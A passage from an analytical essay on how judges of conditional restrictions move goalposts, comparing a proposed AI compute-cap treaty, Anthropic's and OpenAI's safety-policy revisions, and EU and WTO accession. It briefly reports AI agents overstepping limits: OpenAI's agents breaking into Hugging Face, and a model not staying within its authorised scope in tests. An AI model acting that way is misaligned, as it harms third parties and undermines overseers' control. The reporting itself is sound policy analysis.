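| Outsider complies, incumbent shifts for one year | −40 | 80 + 30 − 50 = 60 |
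| Outsider complies, incumbent shifts for two years | −40 | 80 + 60 − 50 = 90 |
| Outsider expects a shift and leaves | 0 | 0 |

Once the outsider has complied, the incumbent does better by shifting the condition for two years (90) than by keeping its word (80). But an outsider that foresees this will leave at the start, and the incumbent will get nothing, whereas a binding promise would have earned it 80. If outsiders believe that seven in ten incumbents would shift the condition, but can't tell which, they will also turn down the three that wouldn't. Both kinds of incumbent therefore have a reason to bind themselves before anyone signs.

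This result depends on the outsider being able to leave. If the outsider stays under the cap but gives up on meeting the condition, and the restriction continues by default, the incumbent collects 30 a year without having to refuse anyone. In the third year its total passes the 80 it would have got from an honest lift. An incumbent in that position may be happy for outsiders to give up. The MIRI draft's withdrawal terms make leaving hard, so outsiders would have little leverage.

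The assumption that a shift leaves the outsider with nothing is also too harsh. If lifting the restriction late is still worth 50 to the outsider, it gains 10 by complying even when the incumbent is certain to shift. The incumbent could then shift every time and keep the outsider's cooperation.

Added requirements can do more damage because of hold-up. Suppose that after the outsider has spent its 40, the incumbent asks for a security audit that costs another 50. The first 40 is gone either way, so the outsider compares 50 with 100 and agrees. If the incumbent then asks for a further 30, the outsider has even more reason to agree. It has then spent 120 on a lift worth 100, although each step made sense if it believed that no more demands would follow. European Union accession offers some evidence on how often real outsiders keep paying and how often they give up.

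### Incumbents that restrict themselves

So far the incumbent has lost nothing from the restriction itself. The MIRI draft, however, would cap American and Chinese training runs along with everyone else's. If the incumbent loses 10 a year in growth and medical progress under the cap, delay still leaves it 20 a year better off. If it loses 45, delay leaves it 15 a year worse off, and it will want the restriction to end early.

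The two founding members would still keep several advantages. American and Chinese companies own most of the strongest existing models, which Scher and colleagues would leave in use, so a freeze would protect those companies from newcomers. Each government could use its veto over carve-outs to demand favours, and its inspectors would learn what laboratories in other countries were working on.

But under a cap, developers would give up whatever the next models could do, and the fastest-moving developers would give up the most. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so a company in its position might expect to pull further ahead without a cap. A company whose rivals were catching up would have more reason to favor a freeze.

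Incumbents' public positions in 2026 only partly match the first premise. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Nvidia's position is easy to explain, because it sells the chips. Developers with a lead might well welcome a slowdown, although supporting a voluntary one commits them to very little. Trump's position fits the premise least, because his government leads in AI and would be a judge under the MIRI draft. If the United States joined an agreement while its government still held this view, the greater danger might be lifting restrictions too early.

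Even then, China could keep the cap in place by withholding consent. The first premise therefore has to hold for only one of the two judges.

### Judges who delay because they are afraid

A judge may also delay because it thinks lifting the restrictions would be dangerous. Amodei says that he was already working on AI risks in 2016, before he co-founded Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic was meanwhile speeding up its own development and, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports, preparing to go public. Amodei's public statements would fit either a leader who calls for a slowdown to protect his lead or one who is frightened by what he sees inside his own company.

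Penalties work differently on a judge that sincerely fears disaster. Suppose it puts the harm from a disastrous lift at 1,000 and the chance of disaster at 10 percent, for an expected loss of 100. A reputational penalty of 50 for delaying won't persuade it to lift the restriction, and probably shouldn't. But a judge that puts the chance at 3 percent expects a loss of only 30, so the same penalty would push it to lift the restriction despite its honest doubt. A penalty strong enough to stop selfish delay will therefore also make some judges lift restrictions despite sincere worries. Anyone who thinks a mistaken lift would be irreversible should want a way to tell selfish delay from sincere worry before making the penalty large.

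### How Anthropic revised its own restrictions

No state has yet had to honour a condition for lifting restrictions on frontier AI, but AI companies have written conditional restrictions for themselves and judge whether they have met the conditions. If self-interest drives revisions, we would expect a company to loosen its own restrictions. Anthropic has the longest record with restrictions of this kind.

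Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original text, which PC Gamer quotes, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its ability to comply with its safety procedures. Adequate safeguards were in effect the condition for lifting such a pause.

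The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the announcement of version 3.0 set out the later changes. The main ones are:

| Version | Looser | Stricter | Reason given for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; a threshold for models that can copy themselves no longer triggers safeguards automatically | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Frequent tests crowded out better ones; such models did not yet need the stronger safeguards |
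| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | None | The main threats at this level do not depend on insiders stealing a model |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general duty to pause | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, some outside review | One company pausing alone could make the world less safe |

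Anthropic loosened some requirements just as they began to constrain it. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that under version 1.0 it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The next version doubled the interval. Version 2.2, which narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, took effect shortly before Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. The explanations for both changes are plausible, since rushed tests tend to be poor and few employees are able to steal a model. But both revisions also made it easier for Anthropic to comply.

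Version 3.0 was a much bigger change. Two weeks before it took effect, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds for AI research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model passed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels alone. It cited the research organisation RAND's judgment that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

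The policy bases its argument on collective action. If one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable, although competition was foreseeable in 2023, when the company made the pledge. Since then, it had mainly learned that governments would not step in as soon as it had hoped.

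The pause now applies only in limited circumstances. If Anthropic is building a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That duty ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short. Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions are met, and its board can change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concludes that the arrangement rests on trust and argues that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

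This comes close to goalpost-shifting as defined earlier, although two facts count in Anthropic's favour. It had always described the policy as a living document. It also considered defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but rejected the idea as contrary to the policy's spirit. By changing the policy openly, Anthropic at least told people that the pledge was gone, when it could have quietly redefined "adequate" and gone on claiming to honour it.

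The policy's later history fits the prediction less well. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. That month it also clarified its threshold for AI research, which version 3.0 had defined as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers had pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall pace of progress, and Anthropic said it meant the pace. The pace is probably harder to double, so the clarification suited the company, but it also prevented Anthropic from later claiming that "dramatic" acceleration meant three times as fast.

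On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR had calculated that figures in Anthropic's private August report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. A company looking for an excuse to wait could have cited that disagreement.

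Yet the admission also had milder consequences than it would once have had. Under the current policy, reaching the threshold leads to closer monitoring of AI development, ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments and published reports. Under the older versions, a similar finding could have forced a pause, because Anthropic doubted that it could build the required safeguards alone. The statement also appeared in a share prospectus, where a company can be held legally liable for misleading investors. So the admission shows that a company can rule against itself, but not that it would do so if the result were a pause.

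### OpenAI's framework and the Astra decisions

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. In an April 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It presented this as a response to shifts among frontier developers. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reports that this clause became a focus of criticism, and that the same revision made testing for AI's potential to spread disinformation voluntary.

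OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's version 3.0 both tie a company's restrictions to its rivals' behaviour. This is sensible for each company on its own, but if several developers adopt similar terms, one careless release could give all the others grounds to relax their restrictions. OpenAI's four promises slow this down, though OpenAI decides whether it has kept them.

The next revision, by contrast, moved toward stricter rules. In August 2026, as its models approached or crossed the old thresholds, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It announced stricter monitoring and earlier safeguards, although a simple reading of the incentives would predict looser rules then. It had also paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and its largest planned run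 of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, was still on hold. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, told reporters that researchers could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

OpenAI also changed who applies the rules. In late July it broke up its Preparedness team and spread the team's duties across other teams, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT that cites the Financial Times. The framework stayed in force, but no single team was now responsible for assessing the most extreme risks.

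OpenAI then applied its highest cyber category, Critical, to its own flagship. The category covers models that can independently find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said on 7 August that it could not rule this out for GPT-6 Astra, and paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classed the model as Critical, although it could have argued that the evidence was still preliminary.

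But the classification did not prevent a launch. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The decision about the next model is better evidence, because OpenAI gave up revenue to keep to a standard that it could have rewritten. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it was holding the model back, and acknowledged that its new requirements slow its releases.

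These decisions fit the modest prediction that a company weighs what it would lose by obeying its rule against what it would lose by breaking it. They rule out the simpler prediction that whoever writes a restriction will always loosen it when it starts to constrain them. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the attack became public within days. After that, releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been much riskier for the company. In the worked example, this is like raising the penalty for breaking a promise from 50 to several hundred.

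Neither company's record applies directly to a treaty. Anthropic gave up its pause because its rivals were free to continue, and an agreement that bound those rivals would remove much of that excuse. A public accident seems to have made OpenAI stricter, but that kind of event would not put pressure on an incumbent that kept a cap in place too long. The harm from such a delay is treatments nobody develops and companies nobody starts, which are much harder to notice than a break-in.

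## Conditions added during European Union accession

European Union accession is closer to what a restricted state would face under an AI treaty, because governments judge an outsider that is trying to satisfy them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI were judging restrictions on themselves. The Union offers membership in return for specified reforms, a practice called conditionality, and thirteen countries have joined on those terms since 2004. North Macedonia has been a candidate since 2005, and its list of requirements has grown several times since then.

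### How a country joins

At its Copenhagen summit, the European Council (1993), which consists of the member states' leaders, promised the countries of Central and Eastern Europe that they could join as soon as they met certain conditions. These are now called the Copenhagen criteria:

- stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities
- a functioning market economy that can cope with competition inside the Union
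- the ability to take on the obligations of membership, which in practice means adopting and applying the whole body of EU law

The leaders later extended the promise to the Western Balkans. In 1995 they also asked candidates to build an administration able to enforce EU law. This new condition is easy to defend, since the other members gain little from a law that nobody enforces.

In the Copenhagen text, the leaders also called the Union's capacity to absorb new members "an important consideration". A candidate can't make the existing members ready for it by reforming its own courts. When the leaders discussed absorption capacity again in 2006, they said it was not a new criterion. In *European Council says EU "absorption capacity" is not a criterion*, a column for the news agency Agence Europe, Riccardi explained that outsiders had feared a covert way of shutting them out. Riccardi thought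 the substance hadn't changed. Nobody had set a threshold for this capacity or a way to measure it, so any government that wanted to delay enlargement could cite it.

The European Commission, the Union's executive, examines each application, compares the candidate's laws with the Union's, and reports every autumn on the candidate's progress. The member states make the decisions, and until now they have had to agree unanimously at almost every step: granting candidate status, opening talks, adopting the framework for them, and opening and closing each part of the talks. The talks cover 33 policy areas, called chapters, grouped into six clusters. At the end, every member state has to ratify the accession treaty.

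Opening six clusters and closing 33 chapters takes 39 unanimous decisions, so even rare objections can add up. If each decision carried a 1 percent chance that some government would refuse, a candidate would have a 68 percent chance (0.99³⁹) of getting through without a block. At 3 percent, its chance would fall to about 30 percent. This calculation treats the decisions as independent, but in practice a government with a grievance tends to block repeatedly. A block also usually delays accession rather than ending it.

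### North Macedonia's case

North Macedonia applied in 2004 and became a candidate in December 2005. In October 2009 the Commission recommended opening talks. It repeated this recommendation for years, but made it conditional on reforms in 2015 and 2016, after a wiretapping scandal.

Greece blocked North Macedonia's accession talks because the country then called itself the Republic of Macedonia, and Macedonia is also a region of northern Greece. The dispute dated from 1991, so the objection was no surprise, but the Union had granted the country candidate status without requiring a new name, and the Copenhagen criteria do not cover a country's name. Greece had also opposed the country's NATO membership over the name, which the International Court of Justice ruled in 2011 was a breach of an earlier agreement. In June 2018 the two governments signed the Prespa Agreement, under which the country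 would become North Macedonia. Its parliament amended the constitution in January 2019 with 81 votes, one more than it needed.

Greece dropped its objection, and in May 2019 the Commission again recommended opening talks with North Macedonia. France refused in October because President Emmanuel Macron wanted the Union to reform itself and its accession procedure before it started talks with any new country. North Macedonia could do nothing to meet this condition, since only the Union could make those reforms.

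The Commission responded with a new methodology in February 2020. It grouped the chapters into clusters and put the courts, corruption and democratic institutions into a "fundamentals" cluster that opens first and closes last. The methodology also made it easier to stop or reverse talks with a candidate that backslides. These changes made accession somewhat harder, because slow progress on the fundamentals can now delay the rest of the talks. France was satisfied, and in March 2020 EU leaders approved the start of talks.

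Bulgaria then refused to approve the negotiating framework in November 2020. It objected to how North Macedonia taught the two countries' shared history, disputed that Macedonian was a separate language from Bulgarian, and accused Skopje of neglecting a 2017 friendship treaty. The Union had long expected Balkan candidates to keep good relations with their neighbours. Bulgaria interpreted this expectation to include questions of history and language, which few people would have guessed from the wording. However, Bulgaria had published its demands in October 2019, before the leaders approved the talks.

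In 2022 France, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, brokered a compromise. According to Fakti's *Why North Macedonia Is Treading Water on Its Path to the EU*, Bulgaria lifted its veto, and North Macedonia agreed to amend its constitution again, this time to name Bulgarians among its recognised communities. The talks formally began that July, but no negotiating cluster can open until parliament passes the amendment by a two-thirds majority, which the government that accepted the deal didn't have.

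| Step | What it asked of North Macedonia | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Greek block, 2009–2018 | A new name | Addition |
| French block, October 2019 | Nothing | Plain veto |
| New methodology, February 2020 | Earlier and steadier progress on courts and corruption | Raised bar |
| Bulgarian block, November 2020 | Concessions on history and language | Reinterpretation of "good neighbourly relations", backed by a veto |
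| Negotiating framework, July 2022 | A constitutional amendment naming Bulgarians | Addition, which Skopje accepted |

Of these changes, the new methodology seems most likely to be an honest revision. The Union had learned from earlier talks that candidates could close many easy chapters while their courts stayed weak, and it offered the new approach to Montenegro and Serbia too. The 2022 addition is harder to judge. Protecting minorities is one of the Copenhagen criteria, so a defender could say that the amendment only spells out what the Union had always required. But North Macedonia's 2021 census counted about 3,500 Bulgarians in a population of 1.8 million, a figure that Bulgarian politicians dispute. The Commission probably would not have made so much depend on this amendment if Bulgaria had not been a member.

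Politicians still disagree about whether the demand is bilateral or European. Thomas Waitz, the European Parliament's lead member on North Macedonia, doesn't want bilateral disputes to obstruct accession, but he considers the amendment a European matter. Nova's *ЕК отчете безпрецедентен напредък на Черна гора, Албания, Молдова и Украйна* (2026) reports that a Bulgarian colleague, Andrey Kovachev, asked the Commission to define "bilateral issue", and that the enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, promised a written answer. It would have been more useful to define the term before so much depended on it.

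The table also shows a weakness of unanimity. Greece wanted the country to change its name, France wanted a new accession procedure, and each withdrew its objection once it got what it wanted. Both were fairly consistent, but to Skopje the Union as a whole seemed to move the goalposts every time the country got near them. When every judge has a veto, the outsider has to meet all of their demands and may learn of the next one only after meeting the last, even if every judge keeps its word.

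### The deadlock in late 2026

As of late November 2026, North Macedonia has not opened any clusters. Kos ranks it among the candidates whose laws are best prepared, but says the "handbrake" is still on. Fakti's *North Macedonian media comment on EC report* says the Commission found in its November report that nobody had tried to adopt the amendment. Gert Jan Koopman, the Commission's top enlargement official, argues that no member state is blocking the country, and that it is stuck because it won't do what it knows is necessary.

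He is right on the narrow point that insisting on this condition now is not goalpost-shifting, since the Union has not changed it since North Macedonia accepted it in 2022. But North Macedonia accepted it seventeen years into the accession process, during which it had already changed its name, much as one would expect from the hold-up problem.

North Macedonia's present government, which took office in 2024, wants guarantees that the constitutional amendment won't lead to new demands from Bulgaria. In 2025 it went further, saying it would amend the constitution only if Bulgaria first approved the country's EU membership, ABC News' *North Macedonia’s path toward full EU membership stalled by impasse with Bulgaria* reports. António Costa, the president of the European Council, replied that there was no longer room to ask for more. In June 2026 he repeated that the country had to carry out its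 2022 commitments "and nothing more", according to Reporter.gr's *Κόστα σε Βόρεια Μακεδονία*.

Costa is probably sincere, but he doesn't control Bulgaria's vote. The Union also expects North Macedonia to implement the friendship treaty in good faith. The treaty's joint commission on history met four times between September 2025 and March 2026 without concrete results, which a Bulgarian government could cite if it wanted to object again.

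### Judges who arrived after the promise

Bulgaria joined the Union in January 2007, just over a year after North Macedonia became a candidate, so it was not among the member states assessing North Macedonia's candidacy when the process began. Croatia likewise joined a year after its neighbour Montenegro opened accession talks in June 2012.

Croatia now has eight demands, which tportal's *Hrvatska ne popušta, Crna Gora želi u EU* lists. They include compensation for people held in a prison camp in the 1990s, help in tracing 14 missing Croatians, the return of a training ship, a new name for a municipal swimming pool, and confirmation of the border. In October 2026, at the request of Croatian Prime Minister Andrej Plenković, EU leaders removed a reference to closing Montenegro's remaining chapters by the end of the year.

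Croatia published the eight demands in late 2023, so they were not new when Montenegro neared the end of its accession process. Croatia calls them limited, clearly defined and achievable, and a fixed list is better for Montenegro than an open-ended one. By November, Montenegro had met two of the eight, according to Таралеж's *Хърватският премиер*, a report on a Bulgarian news site.

The border demand is harder to defend, because Croatia is asking for more than Slovenia finally asked of it. Croatia joined while its border with Slovenia was still in dispute. Slovenia had blocked Croatia's talks until the two agreed in 2009 to let arbitrators decide. Montenegro's president, Jakov Milatović, now proposes going to court or arbitration if negotiation fails, which is roughly the arrangement that allowed Croatia to join. Infostart's *Egy határvita boríthatja Montenegró uniós álmát* (2026) reports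 that Plenković rejects arbitration because of Croatia's bad experience with Slovenia. He has some reason to, since a leak in 2015 exposed improper contacts between the Slovenian arbitrator and the Slovenian government.

### When the technical assessor had already said yes

Bulgaria has also faced added conditions. It and Romania joined the Union in 2007 but stayed outside the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks. To join Schengen, the two countries had to meet the requirements of their accession treaty by passing a technical evaluation of areas such as border control and police cooperation, and then winning a unanimous vote. In June 2011 the Union's ministers agreed that both had passed the evaluation.

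That September, the Netherlands and Finland refused to admit them, citing corruption and weak courts. Corruption was a relevant concern, since smugglers can bribe even well-equipped border guards. But the Union was monitoring corruption in the two countries through a separate procedure, which the treaty had not made a condition for Schengen. In December 2022 Austria blocked both countries over irregular migration, which was another added condition. Checks ended at airports and seaports in March 2024 and at land borders on 1 January 2025, thirteen and a half years after the technical verdict.

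Kosovo had a similar experience with visas. In 2012 the Commission gave it a list of about 95 requirements for visa-free travel to the Schengen area. One of the last to be met was a border agreement with Montenegro, which was so unpopular that opposition members let off tear gas in parliament to stop it. Parliament ratified it in March 2018, and in July the Commission confirmed that Kosovo had met every requirement. France and the Netherlands remained sceptical, and the member states did not agree on a position for more than four years. Kosovo's citizens could travel without visas from January 2024.

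Neither France nor the Netherlands could have caused that delay with a veto, because visa exemptions need only a qualified majority, meaning at least 55 percent of the participating states with at least 65 percent of their population. Ministers left the matter undecided, as the committee in the hypothetical time-horizon clause could do. The 2022 compromise finally helped by setting a date. It tied the exemption to the launch of a new electronic travel-authorisation system, but added that the exemption would start by 1 January 2024 in any case. The system wasn't ready by then, so without the date Kosovo would have gone on waiting.

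### What lost credibility does to reform

In a 2004 article, Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier gave the standard account of when conditionality works. In their external incentives model, a government weighs the Union's reward against the political harm the reforms would do it at home. It is more likely to comply if the conditions are clear, the reward is large and will come soon, and few people at home can block the reforms. It must also believe that it will get the reward if it complies and not otherwise. The worked example of the outsider that gives up 40 for a chance of 100 simplifies the same idea.

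They tested the model against two alternatives, using studies of how countries in Central and Eastern Europe had adopted EU rules. One was that governments adopt the rules because they come to see them as legitimate, and the other was that governments are looking for solutions to their own problems. Incentives explained most of what happened, especially once membership was a realistic prospect. In 2020 they revisited the model and still found it useful, but the promise of membership was less credible in the Western Balkans, and governments there often had more to lose at home by complying.

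A statistical study published in 2008 by Schimmelfennig and Hanno Scholtz supports the same conclusion. It covered 36 countries in Eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean from 1988 to 2004, and compared how democratic each country was with what the Union was offering it, controlling for economic development and contact with democratic neighbours. An offer of membership in return for political reform had a strong and robust association with democracy. Lesser offers, such as partnership and cooperation, had no reliable effect.

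This supports the view that the promise matters, though the study can't separate the effect of an offer's credibility from the effect of its size. The Union may also have offered membership to countries that were already more likely to democratise. The study didn't measure what happens when the Union changes a condition partway through, and individual cases are the best evidence available on that question.

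North Macedonia made a painful constitutional change in 2019, with good reason to expect that talks would follow. After the French veto, its prime minister, Zoran Zaev, who had risked his career on the new name, called an early election. No government since has secured the votes for another amendment. UA.News' *North Macedonia has not opened a single EU negotiation cluster* cites a survey in which 71 percent of respondents supported joining the Union but only 24 percent supported the amendment. Among ethnic Macedonians, support for the amendment was 11 percent. The president, Gordana Siljanovska-Davkova, says the country has amended its constitution 26 times, mostly under outside pressure, according to Tv Klan's *Dy dekada pritje për BE-në, një tjetër pengesë nga Bullgaria* (2026).

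The survey figures don't separate people who oppose the amendment because they expect further demands from people who dislike the amendment itself. The second group might oppose it even if Bulgaria could not break its promise.

Reforms with a quick and predictable reward have gone better. Under a separate Growth Plan, the Union pays Western Balkan governments as they complete agreed reforms. By November 2026, these governments had together completed 63 percent of the required steps, up from 38 percent a year earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *Western Balkans edge closer to EU as Brussels demands more reforms*. The external incentives model would predict this, although governments may also be choosing the easier reforms first.

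### The Union's reasons for refusing

The candidates cause some of the delay themselves. In its 2026 report, the Commission found that corruption remains widespread in North Macedonia and that the country had made no progress against it. Albeu's *European Commission report on North Macedonia* adds that high-level cases often run past the legal time limit before they reach a verdict. Because a country can pass every required law and still let cases expire, counting only the laws would reward reforms that are not carried out.

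The European Union admitted Bulgaria and Romania too early, in 2007, despite known problems in their courts, and the Commission kept monitoring them until 2023. Once they were members, the Union had lost its strongest means of pressure. Its treaties contain no procedure for expelling a member, and suspending a member's voting rights requires all the others to agree that it has seriously breached the Union's values. Admitting a country too early is therefore very hard to undo, which is a good reason to set demanding conditions and check that they are met in practice.

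The technical assessor isn't neutral either. The Commission's enlargement department exists to bring countries in, and Eunews' *Four new countries; the EU needs to rethink its approach* (2026) reports that Kos has celebrated closing more chapters in nine months than in any comparable period for 25 years. Governments that will have to share budgets and votes with a new member may reasonably want to judge for themselves.

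The law also supports them. Under Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union, admitting a member requires a unanimous Council, the European Parliament's consent and ratification by every member state. No government ever gave up its right to refuse, and the 1993 promise always came with the remark about absorption capacity. A veto can also produce results that an outsider may think fair. In October 2026 Hungary stopped blocking two of Ukraine's clusters after Ukraine extended the rights of national minorities in education, according to the Romanian report *UE elimină o formulare-cheie despre aderarea Ucrainei și Republicii Moldova*.

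These are good arguments for refusing a candidate that falls short, but they are weaker when the objection is unrelated to the candidate's readiness. Corruption in North Macedonia might well justify keeping the fundamentals cluster open for ten years, but it doesn't explain why the cluster can't open at all. Ukraine, which is fighting a war, had opened four clusters by October 2026.

### Replacing unanimity at the intermediate steps

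Germany and Slovenia have proposed using unanimity less often in accession talks. In January 2026, 16 member states were in favour and about ten firmly defended their vetoes, according to The Brussels Times' opinion article *EU enlargement standoff*. A month earlier, Hungary had given the majority another reason to object to vetoes by blocking the Council's annual conclusions on enlargement against the other 26 members (European Western Balkans, *Hungary vetoes Council conclusions, Denmark issues Presidency conclusions*, 2025).

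On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed letting a qualified majority open clusters and take other interim decisions. Swissinfo's *Bruselas plantea suspender el voto de los nuevos socios* reports that starting talks and admitting a member would still require unanimity. An earlier draft had included an "emergency brake" for governments that saw a threat to their vital national interests, according to Таралеж's *ЕК подготвя промяна на правилата за вземане на решения в ЕС*. The switch to majority voting would itself need unanimous consent. Deschide.md's *Consiliul European cere reforme pentru extinderea UE și pregătirea instituțiilor europene* reports that the leaders took note of the proposals later that month and asked the Council to examine them. As of late November, unanimity still applies.

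The Union has already relaxed unanimity for decisions that set a candidate back, though every government must still agree to move one forward. Under the 2020 methodology, the Commission can propose to suspend talks or withdraw funds from a candidate that backslides. The proposal can pass unless a qualified majority opposes it, so it needs the support of far fewer governments.

Majority voting on interim steps would have removed many of the 39 points at which a member state could block a candidate, but not the last one, ratification of the accession treaty. This could make hold-up worse, because a candidate might complete every reform before learning whether Bulgaria or Croatia would ratify. However, blocking a finished treaty that 26 other governments want is far more conspicuous than holding up a single chapter, and a government might hesitate to do it over a dispute as minor as one about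 a swimming pool.

Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes Internal Reforms For EU Enlargement* describes another of the Commission's ideas, under which new members would be unable to veto some decisions about the remaining candidates. If Montenegro joined before Albania, for instance, it couldn't delay Albania's accession to extract a concession. The rule would not apply to existing members such as Bulgaria and Croatia.

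### Joining a club and getting out from under a limit

An AI agreement could easily have the same gap between the technical verdict and the political one. If inspectors certified that a country had met every safety condition but any council member could still veto a higher compute limit, the certificate would have about as much effect as the Commission's 2009 recommendation. A council member could also demand something unrelated to AI in return for its vote, such as a concession on trade or territory. Members admitted later could bring their own grievances, as Bulgaria and Croatia did.

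Breaking a promise to lift a compute cap is harder to justify morally than turning down an applicant to the European Union. No state has a right to join, and a rejected candidate keeps its own laws, its trade and its freedom to do something else. A state under a compute cap has given up something it could otherwise do, in return for a promise that the cap will end. Schengen is the closer parallel, because Bulgaria and Romania were already bound by the duties of membership while they waited for other members to lift the checks on their citizens.

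The consequences of a mistaken approval also differ. Admitting an unsuitable member to the EU can waste money and paralyse decisions for decades, but that is far less serious than the irreversible loss of control that Scher and colleagues fear. That risk would justify much longer delays than the EU's reasons do, provided the delays are about safety. Greece's objection to North Macedonia's name, by comparison, had nothing to do with whether the country could apply EU law.

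North Macedonia is also an extreme case. The thirteen countries that joined between 2004 and 2013 faced the same unanimity rule, and some joined within ten years of applying. Most of them applied when the existing members badly wanted enlargement to succeed. The judges of an AI treaty are much less certain to want the cap to end, and the MIRI draft gives the decision to the two states with the largest lead to protect.

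## World Trade Organization accession, where no list of terms is fixed

North Macedonia could argue that the Copenhagen criteria don't mention a country's name. A country applying to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for most international trade, has no such list to cite. Article XII of the Marrakesh Agreement, the WTO's founding treaty, lets a state join "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO", but doesn't specify what the terms should cover or how demanding they can be. In *WTO Accession* (Conway 2005), the economist Simon Evenett says this seems paradoxical for an organisation that calls itself rules-based.

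### The accession procedure

When a country applies, the members set up a working party to examine its trade policies. Any member can join, and working parties have ranged from a handful of members to about 50 for Russia (Davis and Wilf, *Joining the Club*, 2017). The applicant describes its trade laws in a memorandum and answers members' questions about them. It also negotiates separately with each interested member over goods and services, on what UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, calls the bilateral tracks. Any concession to one member then applies to all of them.

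Article XII requires only a two-thirds majority to approve the negotiated terms, but in practice members decide by consensus, so a single member can withhold approval to demand more. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the applicant then ratifies the deal and becomes a member 30 days after notifying the WTO.

One member can also stop the talks from starting. Iran applied in 1996, but the United States refused to approve a working party until 2005, when it wanted to encourage Iran in nuclear talks. Until then, according to Davis and Wilf, American officials said each time the matter came up that they were still reviewing Iran's trade policies. From 2011 to 2015 the working party did little because members would not agree on a chair.

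Because WTO accession has no fixed list of terms, a member that wants more from an applicant can simply ask for it, without stretching an existing criterion as Bulgaria did with "good neighbourly relations". Nobody can compare the demand with an earlier text to show that the terms have changed. Most new demands count as ordinary bargaining because they break no earlier promise. Applicants do, however, rely on what earlier entrants accepted and on what members told them earlier in their own talks.

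China had some reason to feel misled. It applied in 1986 to join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. The talks called for moderate economic reforms and advanced quickly until members suspended them over the Tiananmen massacre in 1989. After the talks reopened in 1992, members asked for much larger changes, and China didn't join the WTO until 2001. Some of the extra demands were honest revision, since the WTO replaced the GATT in 1995 and added rules on services and intellectual property that bound every member. Those rules don't explain the three-year suspension, however. Davis and Wilf extrapolate that China's trade in 2001 might have been more than twice as large if it had joined in 1989.

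### Whether the price of entry has risen

*WTO Accession*, a World Bank note by Evenett and Primo Braga (2005), studied the first 20 countries to join after 1995, from Ecuador and Bulgaria to Nepal and Cambodia. The next year they published a chapter on the subject called "WTO Accession: Moving the Goalposts?". The 2005 note treats an entrant's concessions as what it gives in exchange for membership. One of these is the "tariff binding", a ceiling on the tariff a country may charge, so a lower ceiling is a larger concession.

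| Part of the price | What Evenett and Primo Braga found |
|---|---|
| Waiting time | Rose to about ten years for recent entrants |
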